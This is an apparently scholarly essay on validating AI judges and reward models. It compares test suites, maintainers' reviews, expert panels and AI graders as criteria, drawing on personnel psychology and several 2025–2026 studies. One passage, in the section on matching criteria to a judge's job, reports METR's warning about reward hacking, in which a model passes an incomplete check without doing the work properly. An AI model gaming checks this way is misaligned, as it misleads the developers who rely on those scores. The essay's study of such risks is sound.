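Automatic checks avoid many of the problems with votes and purchases, because they don't depend on anyone's taste, mood or existing intentions. For code, the usual check is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. For an agent that operates a computer, a script typically checks the result, for example whether a form contains the right entries.

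Industrial psychologists had similar reasons for counting the units workers produced. A count is easy to get and looks objective, but someone has to inspect the units to know how good they are. Automatic checks also give nearly the same verdict each time they run on the same work, so their reliability is close to 1 even when the verdict is wrong.

### What tests leave out

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human review on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task and had written tests for their solutions. The agent never saw these tests, and its attempts passed them 38% of the time.

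METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that the project could not have accepted any of them without substantial extra work, not even the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other faults such as code that would be hard to maintain, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that fixing an attempt that had passed would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took.

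Apart from the faults in core function, these problems were almost as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. So the test results gave little information about documentation or formatting, although four attempts are far too few to be sure.

The reviewers in that study were METR's staff, who might have been stricter or more lenient than the projects' maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means adopting it.) The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues, without being told which patches came from an AI.

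The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. The adjusted approval rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the test pass rates. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

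Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem, and a better test suite might have caught those. Both gaps are forms of criterion deficiency, but developers can reduce only the second by writing more tests.

The choice of criterion may affect which model looks best. METR estimated a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

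| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. This order is only suggestive, because the tasks did not vary much in length and the estimates therefore rely on extrapolation. The only firm conclusion METR draws from them is that the tests greatly overstate the time horizons.

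METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a review. Better prompting might have fixed many of the faults, and the newest model tested dates from 2025. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to current models. The study is more useful as evidence that test results and maintainers' judgments can differ on the same code.

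Validating a judge of code against tests can make a worse judge look better. Suppose 100 patches pass their tests, but a maintainer would merge only 50 of them. A judge that accepts exactly those 50 agrees with the tests half the time, while a judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them every time.

### Maintainers as a criterion

A maintainer's review covers much more than a test suite, but it is a personal judgement, with some of the weaknesses of a supervisor's rating. For example, METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted, though they lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on and standards may have changed since then. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether nearly acceptable patches were good enough, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.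 When METR counted AI patches that met this lower standard as successes, scores were still only about half as high as the tests implied.

Dividing by .68 is a rough correction. It rests on 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A model whose patches the maintainers approved 34% of the time would have an adjusted score of 50%, but with those other baselines it would be 62% or 42%. The correction also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never approve bad ones. If they approve a share $f$ of the bad ones, and $m$ is the observed approval rate, the share of good patches is

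$$g=\frac{m-f}{.68-f}$$

With $m=.34$ and $f=.10$, this gives 41% instead of 50%.

The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the Sphinx patches and another all the pytest ones, so the differences could reflect the projects' standards or the individual maintainers'. METR couldn't calculate how well two maintainers agree, because the two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them. A developer who wants to use merge decisions to validate a judge should have at least two maintainers review some of the same patches.

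### What checks score wrongly

Tests that leave out documentation are deficient. Rejecting a solution that works is instead a form of contamination, because the verdict then depends on something irrelevant, such as whether the agent solved the problem the way the test's author expected.

Wrong rejections appear to be uncommon in SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had people screen out unfair tests. METR's maintainers reviewed a non-random selection of failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid solution to only one of the issues. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated". In AI research this usually means that models have seen the tasks or solutions in training. The score is then also contaminated in the psychologists' sense, because part of it reflects memory instead of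 skill.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI tools flagged suspicious tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each of them. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged this second fault to be the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, while the review led by AI agents found it in only 4.1%.

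The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken and these models failed only about 20% of all tasks, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A pass on a broken task might mean the test was too easy, the model guessed an unstated requirement, or it had seen the solution before.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for scoring errors in benchmarks for agents that browse websites and operate desktop software. They examined the agents' actions and screenshots from 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

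| Benchmark | Runs scored as failures | Actually successful | Impossible or broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| **All** | **150** | **16 (10.7%)** | **7 (4.7%)** |

In total, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five recommended books, but the script rejected its answer. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, search engines sometimes blocked the agent with a test meant to keep out bots.

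The researchers' own verdicts are also uncertain. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus 30 others. On these 104 runs, the share of benchmark verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group. Disagreement was to be expected because the sample included all the hardest cases. Without screenshots, the two models found 8 and 6 of the mistaken failures, compared with 14 and 10 when they had them.

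A more serious limit is that Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their results don't show how often a script accepts a run that should have failed. Suppose an agent passes 40 tasks out of 100. If every pass was genuine and 10.7% of the 60 failures were really successes, its true success rate would be about 46%. If the same share of failures were really successes but a quarter of the passes were false, the rate would be about 36%. Finding out whether the published score is too low or too high would require auditing passes as well as failures.

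Wrong rejections can also distort the choice between two judges. A judge that recognised all 16 successes the scripts missed would appear to make 16 mistakes, more than a judge that rejected unexpected wording as the scripts did.

### Checking judges against experts

Many kinds of work have no automatic check. In *From Text to Insight* (*Personnel Psychology*, 2026), Li, Zhou and Xu asked whether language models could assess written work for employers, the kind of rating supervisors usually provide. Human raters and several models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated 744 pieces of work. The researchers then compared both sets of ratings with the consensus of outside experts.

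The best model's ratings correlated .62 with the experts' consensus, compared with .50 for the human raters' combined ratings. The models were also more consistent than the human raters, and the newer models showed very little halo effect.

Because the criterion is a separate panel, both the model and the ordinary raters can be wrong, and the model can be shown to be better than the raters, which would have been impossible if the raters had been the criterion. An organisation that would trust the panel has a good reason to prefer the model to the raters. However, the model's .62 is the highest of several correlations, and the raters' .50 comes from one particular group. A larger or better-trained group might have done better.

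Averaging removes much of the random error from experts' grades, as it does from supervisors' ratings, but only if the experts grade separately. If they discuss each piece of work first, one persuasive expert can sway the rest, and their agreement no longer shows how accurate they are.

Even a very reliable expert consensus can be wrong. For example, the experts may all give higher grades to fluent prose, and a language model may well do the same. A panel also can't tell from reading a business plan whether the business would have succeeded. The best model's correlation of .62 with the consensus guarantees some validity only if the consensus correlates above .78 with the ultimate criterion, because the two squared correlations must add up to more than 1. A correlation that high is believable if the goal is a clear and well-argued text, but much less so if the goal is a profitable decision.

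### When several ratings are reasonable

Anyone who relies on a consensus also assumes that there is one right grade. Guerdan and colleagues object to that assumption and call the problem rating indeterminacy. A rater who finds a comment toxic on one reading and harmless on another still has to choose one label, and that choice becomes part of the criterion.

Suppose a validation set contains 100 comments. Twenty are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless and 30 could reasonably be called either. The human raters happen to mark all the doubtful ones "not toxic". Judge A labels every clear case correctly but marks the doubtful ones "toxic". Judge B agrees with the raters on the doubtful and harmless comments but misses half of the clearly toxic ones. A matches the human labels on 70 comments and B on 90.

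A children's website might want to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic. For that purpose, A is right about all 100 comments and B about only 60. A forum that wants to remove only the clear cases would do better with B. Collecting more labels wouldn't help the website, because the raters would keep resolving the doubtful cases the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. If $p$ is the share of raters who choose "toxic" when they may give only one answer, and $\beta$ is the share of the others who would have accepted "toxic" as well, then the share who find "toxic" reasonable is

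$$q=p+\beta(1-p)$$

If 30% of raters label a comment toxic and $\beta$ is zero, $q$ is also 30%. If $\beta$ is .3, $q$ is 51%, so a filter that removes comments when at least half the raters find "toxic" reasonable would remove this one.

The single answers don't show which case is true. Perhaps 30% of the raters thought only "toxic" was right and 70% thought only "not toxic" was. Or perhaps 60% accepted both and split evenly, while 40% accepted only "not toxic". In both cases 30% of the raters would answer "toxic", but $q$ would be 30% in the first and 60% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears only if the instructions cover every doubtful case, for example by adding a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it.

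In an early version of their paper, they tested how this could affect the choice of a judge for toxic comments. The usual method is to pick the judge that most often matches the majority label, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With $\beta$ at .3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to remove matched the human raters' decisions 34% less often than those of Mistral Small, the best judge.

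The 34% depends on an assumed $\beta$ for the human raters, whose actual value was unknown because they had given only single answers. The researchers tried several values. At zero, the usual method was right to pick Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best judge. To argue that .3 was plausible, the researchers measured $\beta$ in the AI judges, which had answered in both formats, and found values from .04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .44 for Mistral Small. This range shows how much AI judges differ, but it is weak evidence about the human raters.

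In the final version of their paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual methods can, in the worst case, pick a judge that performs 31% worse. On one task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the judge picked by the usual method was also the best one for the intended use.

Fixing the problem may not require much data. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, about 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to estimate how raters resolve doubtful cases, and judges chosen with this estimate did almost as well as those chosen with full response sets.

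### Matching the criterion to the judge's job

Tests are the best of these criteria for a judge that predicts whether code works. Such a judge is useful where tests are missing or too slow, for example when a developer wants to choose among many candidate patches. The developer can validate the judge on tasks that have tests, after checking that those tests accept valid alternative solutions and reject incomplete work.

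Where good tests exist, a developer can run them and will want a judge mainly for what they don't cover. For a judge that approves changes to a particular project, decisions by that project's maintainers are a much better criterion. But the stdlib-js and hypothesis projects in METR's first study are large and have strict standards, so a judge that suits them could be needlessly harsh on a script that someone will use once.

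Reward models need more careful validation, because a model trained on their scores will exploit whatever the criterion missed. METR warns that pushing up scores on an incomplete check may encourage reward hacking, in which a model passes the check without doing the work properly. A test suite that is good enough to compare two finished models may therefore be too narrow to validate a judge whose scores will be used to train the next one.

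Expert consensus is a suitable standard for validating an AI judge of reports, explanations or arguments if an expert can see most of what matters by reading them. It is better than lay users' votes for identifying technical errors, but not for determining whether a beginner can follow an explanation. For a judge that filters content, the developer should collect response sets and decide separately how to handle doubtful cases, because that is a policy question on which experts have no special authority.

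The scripts are still a sensible starting point for computer-use agents. A developer could have people review runs where the judge and the script disagree, whichever one passed the run, to find out which was right. The review should also include some runs where they agree, because both can accept a form that looks complete but contains the wrong date.

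## What happens when another AI judge supplies the outcome score?

Conversations, advice and reports have no test suite, and paying people to grade thousands of them is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often get the outcome score from a second AI judge. A typical study goes like this:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge under study picks the best one. Alternatively, developers train the model on the judge's scores.
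2. A second AI judge grades the chosen answers, or the trained model's new answers.
3. If the grades are good, the developers count them as evidence for the first judge.

If both judges overrate confident answers, the first will pick confident answers and the second will give them high grades, whether or not those answers are better. This is the shared contamination described earlier. Personnel psychologists encountered it when they checked written tests against other written tests.

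### Written tests checked against written tests

The US military's enlistment test is a battery of ten paper-and-pencil tests on subjects such as vocabulary, arithmetic and electronics. Checking it against hands-on performance was expensive, and giving serving soldiers a written test about their job was much cheaper. The National Research Council saw two sources of contamination in that criterion. A written test rewards ease with language, which may not be part of the job, and a multiple-choice question provides a short list of possible answers, which a mechanic doesn't have when diagnosing a broken generator.

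The enlistment test had the same format, so a recruit who was good at paper tests would tend to do well on both. The Council warned in 1991 that the correlation between the two tests "may be spurious".

Researchers had both a written and a hands-on criterion for 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs, and aptitude scores predicted the written one better in all 13. The format shared by the aptitude and written tests probably doesn't fully explain the difference. If the written tests had a reliability of .85 and the hands-on tests .72, the written criterion would give a coefficient about 9% higher even if format made no difference. Aptitude may also predict knowledge of a job better than skill at it. The Council found that the aptitude scores had useful validity against both criteria in every job, so the relationship did not exist only because the tests were written.

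The Army's results for another written test are similar. In nine jobs, scores on a test of what soldiers had learned in training school correlated .61 on average with scores on a written test of job knowledge and .35 with hands-on performance. The shared written format is again only one possible reason for the higher correlation, since the two written tests also covered some of the same material.

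A written criterion could still mislead someone choosing between predictors. For Marine riflemen, verbal, quantitative and technical aptitude predicted the written test about equally well, with verbal slightly the best and technical slightly the worst. Technical aptitude was the best predictor of the hands-on test, where the differences were larger. A recruiter with only the written test results would have seen no reason to prefer technical aptitude.

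### When the test helps decide the answer

Two written tests share a format, but neither affects the other's score. The dependence can be more direct in medicine. Xiao describes incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study contributes to the diagnosis that researchers use to assess it.

Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and that a test comes out positive at random half the time. In 70 cases out of 100, doctors make the diagnosis from other evidence, and the test agrees with them in 35. In the other 30, the evidence is unclear, so they base the diagnosis on the test. The test then agrees with the diagnosis 65% of the time, although it gives no information about the disease.

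The supervisor in SIOP's example, who rates an employee after seeing the employee's test score, is in much the same position as these doctors. So is a person who grades an AI answer while the judge's verdict is visible.

Xiao gives an example from computer security. AVClass uses labels from antivirus products to sort malicious programs into families, and its evaluation used reference labels drawn from related antivirus evidence. When other researchers took the reference families from experts' threat reports instead, AVClass was substantially less accurate. They also used a different set of programs, so the circular labels may explain only part of the drop.

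Xiao also points out that, in the depression study described earlier, the advantage of using language from the diagnostic interview did not carry over to a separate self-report measure.

An AI judge can contribute to its own reference standard too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that pick the better of two answers do so for the right reasons. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons, decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, and was also one of the judges. On all three collections of answer pairs, it had the lowest share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons: 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%, compared with 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9% for GPT-5-thinking. Gemini-3-Pro may well be the best of these judges, but it had a large advantage because it both wrote the reference reasons and did the matching.

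Human annotators repeated 53 of Gemini-3-Pro's decisions about matching reasons and mostly agreed with it (an F1 score of .90, where 1 is perfect). All 53 came from HelpSteer3, a collection in which human reviewers had left comments and Gemini-3-Pro only had to summarise them. In the other two collections, it was given the answer that was supposed to be better and had to generate the reasons itself.

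### A judge inside a search system

The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a version of this problem that could affect a whole field. Researchers use AI judges to grade search results and rank search systems on a leaderboard. Developers can also build the same kind of judge into a search system to reorder results or select training data.

Using the judge to help choose results does improve them, since people who assess them afterwards also find them better. But the leaderboard can no longer measure the improvement properly, because the same judge is grading the results.

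For example, suppose a judge's scores correlate .50 with relevance as people assess it, and system A uses the judge to pick the best of ten results. If the scores follow a normal distribution, A's picks will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scores and .77 above it on people's ratings. System B improves relevance by one standard deviation in ways unrelated to the judge's quirks, so the judge's score for B rises by .50 standard deviations.

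| | Gain according to people | Gain according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| System A | .77 | 1.54 |
| System B | 1.00 | .50 |

Users would be better off with B, but the leaderboard puts A well ahead.

This gets worse as the practice spreads. Researchers first check the judge against people on the systems that exist at the time, and it does well. Builders then adopt the judge because it improves their systems, so it is soon grading systems quite unlike those in the original check. In the extreme case, researchers would define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, and BM25 would get a perfect score.

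The University of New Hampshire article argues that the usual safeguards will not solve this problem, because a builder can train a system against a panel of judges just as they can against one, and models from different families have learned from much of the same text. The article makes an exception for human judgement because nobody can install it as a reusable component.

That claim is a little too strong. Builders can train a reward model on old human votes, and they can tune a system to voters' tastes, as critics of Chatbot Arena feared. But they can't build in people's verdicts on results that don't exist yet. The article's practical recommendation, that researchers collect new human judgements of the current systems in every round, deals with this.

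### Who grades the outcome in reward-model benchmarks?

A benchmark for reward models measures how often they pick the better answer when the benchmark's developers already know which one is better. To show that this accuracy matters, the developers use several reward models to select answers or train a model, grade the results, and correlate the grades with the reward models' accuracy. Each reward model is one case, so the correlation may be based on very few cases.

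*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) relied mostly on outcomes that a program can check, such as answers to maths problems. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relied entirely on an AI judge. Lai and colleagues used a mixture of the two. None of the three used human votes on the selected answers or the trained models' answers.

| Study | Reward models | Checkable outcomes | Human votes | AI verdicts |
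|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues (selecting answers) | 113 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Malik and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of .87 between the models' scores on RewardBench 2 and their average outcomes. Preferences shared by two models can't explain much of this correlation, because a wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong even if it is well written.

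The checkable outcomes are especially useful because AI models helped produce RewardBench 2's answer key. For the questions about factual accuracy, GPT-4o labelled the answers, and Malik and colleagues dropped the cases (around 30%) where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. This part of the benchmark had the strongest correlation with the outcomes, which would be hard to explain if the labels reflected only the two models' preferences.

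Benchmark scores predicted results much less well when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a model by reinforcement learning. The reward model with the highest benchmark score (72.9) was also the best of the 17 at selecting answers, but training on its scores raised the trained model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training with a reward model that had a benchmark score of 49.8 raised the average to 60.2. They found that training went badly when the reward model and the trained model came from different starting models. The high correlation between benchmark scores and success at selecting answers is therefore not evidence that a reward model with a high benchmark score will be good for training.

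Lai and colleagues also found that judges with similar accuracy could produce very different training results. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B both picked the better answer in HelpSteer3 about 74% of the time. Training with Qwen3-14B improved a model's average performance, while training with RRM-32B made it collapse. RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

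Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter score that counts a verdict only if the reasons are also right. On HelpSteer3, this score correlated .95 with the trained models' average performance, compared with .37 for ordinary accuracy. Most of that difference depends on RRM-32B, without which the correlations are .90 and .81.

The average performance combines five benchmarks with checkable answers and three conversational benchmarks designed for AI judges. Separating them gives a different picture.

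| Judge used in training | Average of five checkable benchmarks | Average of three AI-judged benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

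Training with any of these judges lowered the checkable average and raised the AI-judged average. The untrained Qwen3-8B ranks first of the six judges on the checkable average and last on the AI-judged one. The stricter score on HelpSteer3 correlates .84 with the AI-judged average but only .32 with the checkable average, though both correlations are very imprecise with only six judges.

The gains in conversation may still be real. Lai and colleagues trained the models on ordinary chat prompts, and they attribute the losses in maths and coding to a known trade-off. They also penalised answers that were much longer than a reference answer, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gains. But the only evidence that conversation improved comes from AI judges, because maths problems don't test it.

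Ma and colleagues studied whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. They used personal rubrics, which list what each user hopes to find in an answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it, and a reward model had to pick the one that followed it. Qwen2.5-32B then used the same rubrics to grade the selected answers and the trained models' answers, and these grades served as the outcome measure.

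The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome was .26 for selecting answers and .37 for training. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, which with six reward models requires a correlation of about .89. The least accurate reward model on the benchmark came second on both outcomes. Ma and colleagues calculate narrow margins of error for each reward model's accuracy, based on about 1,000 pairs per subject area, but extra pairs can't make up for having only six reward models. The training runs also look unstable, because one trained model scored about .01 in two subject areas and .21 in the third, while the untrained model scored between .12 and .15 in all three.

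Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicted outcomes better than two older ones, but only theirs shares its rubrics with the outcome judge. Sharing them is a legitimate advantage if the rubrics describe what users want, but any mistake in them affects both the benchmark and the outcome, much as the written format affected both the enlistment test and the job knowledge tests.

The outcome judge agreed with people about which answer was better in 97.5% of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs. Those pairs were easy to judge because one answer followed the rubric and the other avoided it. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the answers that followed the rubric an average score of .97 and the others .12. The AI judge's average scores for the answers chosen by the six reward models were much closer together, from .18 to .23. High agreement on the easy pairs doesn't show that the judge can rank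 the six reward models correctly.

### How independent is independent enough?

The source of an outcome score can be more or less independent of the judge under study. From least to most independent, the main options are:

1. the same model
2. another model from the same family
3. a model from another family that learned from the same preference data
4. a model with no known connection to the judge
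5. people who haven't seen the judge's scores
6. a physical or logical check, such as running the code

Direct evidence supports taking the outcome score from a model outside the judge's family. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank the answers that eight models gave to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked answers from their own family higher than other reward models did. All of them ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain this. The effect was slight, but it could matter when two judges' results are close. The comparison doesn't show whether another model from the judge's family is any safer to use than the judge itself.

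Training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on another collection did, and the family effect remained among models trained on the same data. A developer who picks an outcome judge from another company should therefore also find out, if possible, what data it was trained on.

The case for trusting an apparently unrelated model is weaker. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and then collected samples of that behaviour. A group of 151 people rated some of the samples. Three AI judges from different companies each rated all the samples except those from their own company's models.

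One of the five traits was responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. The AI judges' ratings of it correlated .53 with the models' self-descriptions, but people's ratings correlated only .18. People's ratings were noisy, but correcting for that raises the .18 only to .26. Judges from different companies may therefore share something with the models they rate that people don't, and a panel of such judges would not reveal it. Contreras treats this as suggestive because it appeared in only one of the five traits and the difference was barely significant (p = .04).

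Another difference in the same data seems to come mostly from unreliable human ratings rather than from bias in the judges. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. People's ratings had a reliability of only .31, and correcting for that raises their correlation to .79.

AI judges can also make the same errors as human raters. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies on a five-point scale. It gave 61% of them the middle score and almost none of them either of the two lowest scores, which is how supervisors in many companies rate their staff. When the researchers told it to give the lowest score to the worst 20%, it gave that score to 0.2% of executives if it rated them one at a time and 0.8% if it rated five together. It did better with job applications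 that the researchers had written to differ in quality, and its scores came close to the requested distribution when it rated five together.

The pattern changed when the model had objective information. In an earlier experiment, people rated workers on well-defined tasks using noisy measures of performance, and they were lenient when the rating affected a worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini, with the same information, was much more accurate and showed no leniency. Rilke and Sliwka thus find that a model repeats human rating errors mainly when it rates people one at a time and without an objective standard.

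Leniency alone wouldn't distort a validity coefficient, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, though it would inflate a pass rate. Bunching scores in the middle is more harmful because it hides differences between outputs. An outcome judge that can consult test results or a source document is probably safer than one that gives a general opinion, even if both use the same model.

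Human graders are a safer source of outcome scores than another model if they grade new outputs, but they are not fully independent of a reward model trained on human votes. Both may favour bold text and flattery. A physical or logical check avoids these shared preferences, but it can measure the wrong thing. For a judge of conversation, human grades on a few hundred new answers would be better evidence than thousands of solved maths problems, even though the maths problems are more independent.

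## How does personnel psychology recommend choosing a criterion?

Personnel psychologists have no standard recipe for choosing a criterion. In 1991 Gottfredson warned that anyone who searched the literature for specific guidelines on validating one would be disappointed. But her chapter, the US government's rules on hiring tests and the profession's own standards contain most of the ingredients, and they fit together as six steps:

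1. State the decision and analyse the work.
2. Compare the candidate measures.
3. Keep the predictor's scores away from whoever supplies the criterion.
4. Test the criterion itself.
5. Check whether another criterion would change the choice of predictor.
6. Correct for random error only.

The profession's main standard is SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, whose fifth edition the American Psychological Association approved in 2018. SIOP (2024) says the *Principles* apply to all selection procedures, including those that use AI. In 2023 SIOP added guidance on AI-based assessments. A statement on SIOP's behalf to the EEOC, the US agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work, describes this guidance as a supplement to the *Principles*. According to Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, the guidance's main principles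 include that scores should accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome and that they should be consistent on a retest.

SIOP wrote these documents for tests of people, including tests that use AI. Applying them to an AI judge that grades a chatbot's answers is an extrapolation, although the statistics are the same.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a company wants an AI judge to decide which version of its customer-support assistant to release, and it is considering two judges. The "transcript judge" reads only the conversation. The "records judge" can also look up the company's policies and the customer's account. The company could validate the judges against the thumbs-up rate, tickets that customers reopen within a week, a blinded expert audit, or customer retention.

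### State the decision and analyse the work

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures are rules for hiring tests that US federal agencies have used since 1978. Under the Guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000), any validity study should rest on a review of information about the job. A criterion is relevant to the extent that it represents important duties, behaviour or results identified in that review.

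The review comes first because a team that starts with its data will probably find a reason to use whatever it already has. Gottfredson gives the example of the US military, which validated its aptitude tests against training grades. If the jobs depended less on verbal and academic skill than the training did, the services were turning away people who would have done well. Validating the tests against direct measures of job performance might have shown that more applicants were qualified.

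The Guidelines let an employer use production rates, error rates, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it can show that the measure matters in its own setting. That condition makes sense because the most skilled of Bingham and Freyd's toolmakers might have had the shortest service.

In the example, the company has to decide every two weeks whether to replace the current version of the assistant, so it matters more that the judge compares versions fairly than that it catches every bad answer. Staff read 200 recent tickets and conclude that the assistant has to solve the customer's problem, state company policy correctly, and hand over to a person when it can't help. They also notice that tickets about account security are rare, but a wrong answer to one could let a thief into an account. They rank pleasing the customer lower because some customers want refunds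 that the company doesn't owe them.

### Compare the candidate measures

Gottfredson compares criterion measures on five points: validity, reliability, susceptibility to compromise, financial cost, and acceptability to the people with an interest in the measure. Validity here covers what the measure captures and how that relates to the organisation's goals. Susceptibility to compromise is how much validity or reliability changes when an organisation uses the measure extensively.

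These points don't carry equal weight. Gottfredson considers a measure's cost and acceptability irrelevant if it captures the wrong kind of performance. Scoring each measure on every point and adding up the scores would therefore be a mistake, because a cheap and popular measure could get the highest total without being valid.

Gottfredson notes that earlier discussions had only implied the point about compromise. The point probably matters more for AI than for hiring, because developers can train a model directly towards a measure. For example, thumbs-up ratings were better evidence about GPT-4o before OpenAI trained the model on them.

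The company's first assessment looks like this:

| Measure | Validity | Reliability | Susceptibility to compromise | Cost | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate | Shows whether customers were pleased | Unknown, since each customer rates once | High: flattery and needless refunds raise it | Almost none | Managers like it, support staff don't |
| Reopened tickets | Shows unsolved problems that customers notice within a week | Unknown for a single ticket | Medium: the assistant could discourage people from coming back | Almost none | Good |
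| Expert audit | Shows whether answers were correct and complete | Measurable with a second expert | Low if the sample keeps changing | Ten minutes per conversation | Good if the experts grade blind |
| Retention | Close to the company's financial goal, but depends mostly on price and product | Very low as a measure of one conversation | Low | Months of waiting | Good with managers |

Retention is the measure closest to what the company's owners want, but it is useless for this decision. Suppose that 95% of customers normally stay for the next three months, and that a better assistant would raise this by half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about

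$$\frac{16\times .95\times .05}{.005^2}\approx 30{,}000$$

customers using each version, and it would have to wait three months for an answer that it needs in two weeks. It decides to watch retention over the year and to look for its criterion among the other three measures.

### Keep the judge's scores away from the criterion

The Guidelines call for safeguards so that applicants' test scores "do not enter into any judgments of employee adequacy" used as criteria. Otherwise the scores can influence the judgments they are supposed to predict, as in SIOP's example of a supervisor who had seen an employee's test score.

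The legal status of this rule now depends on the agency. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions through disparate-impact liability (liability for a practice that disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it). OPM, which manages the federal civil service, then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The Labor Department repealed its version, effective 26 October 2026, in OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*.

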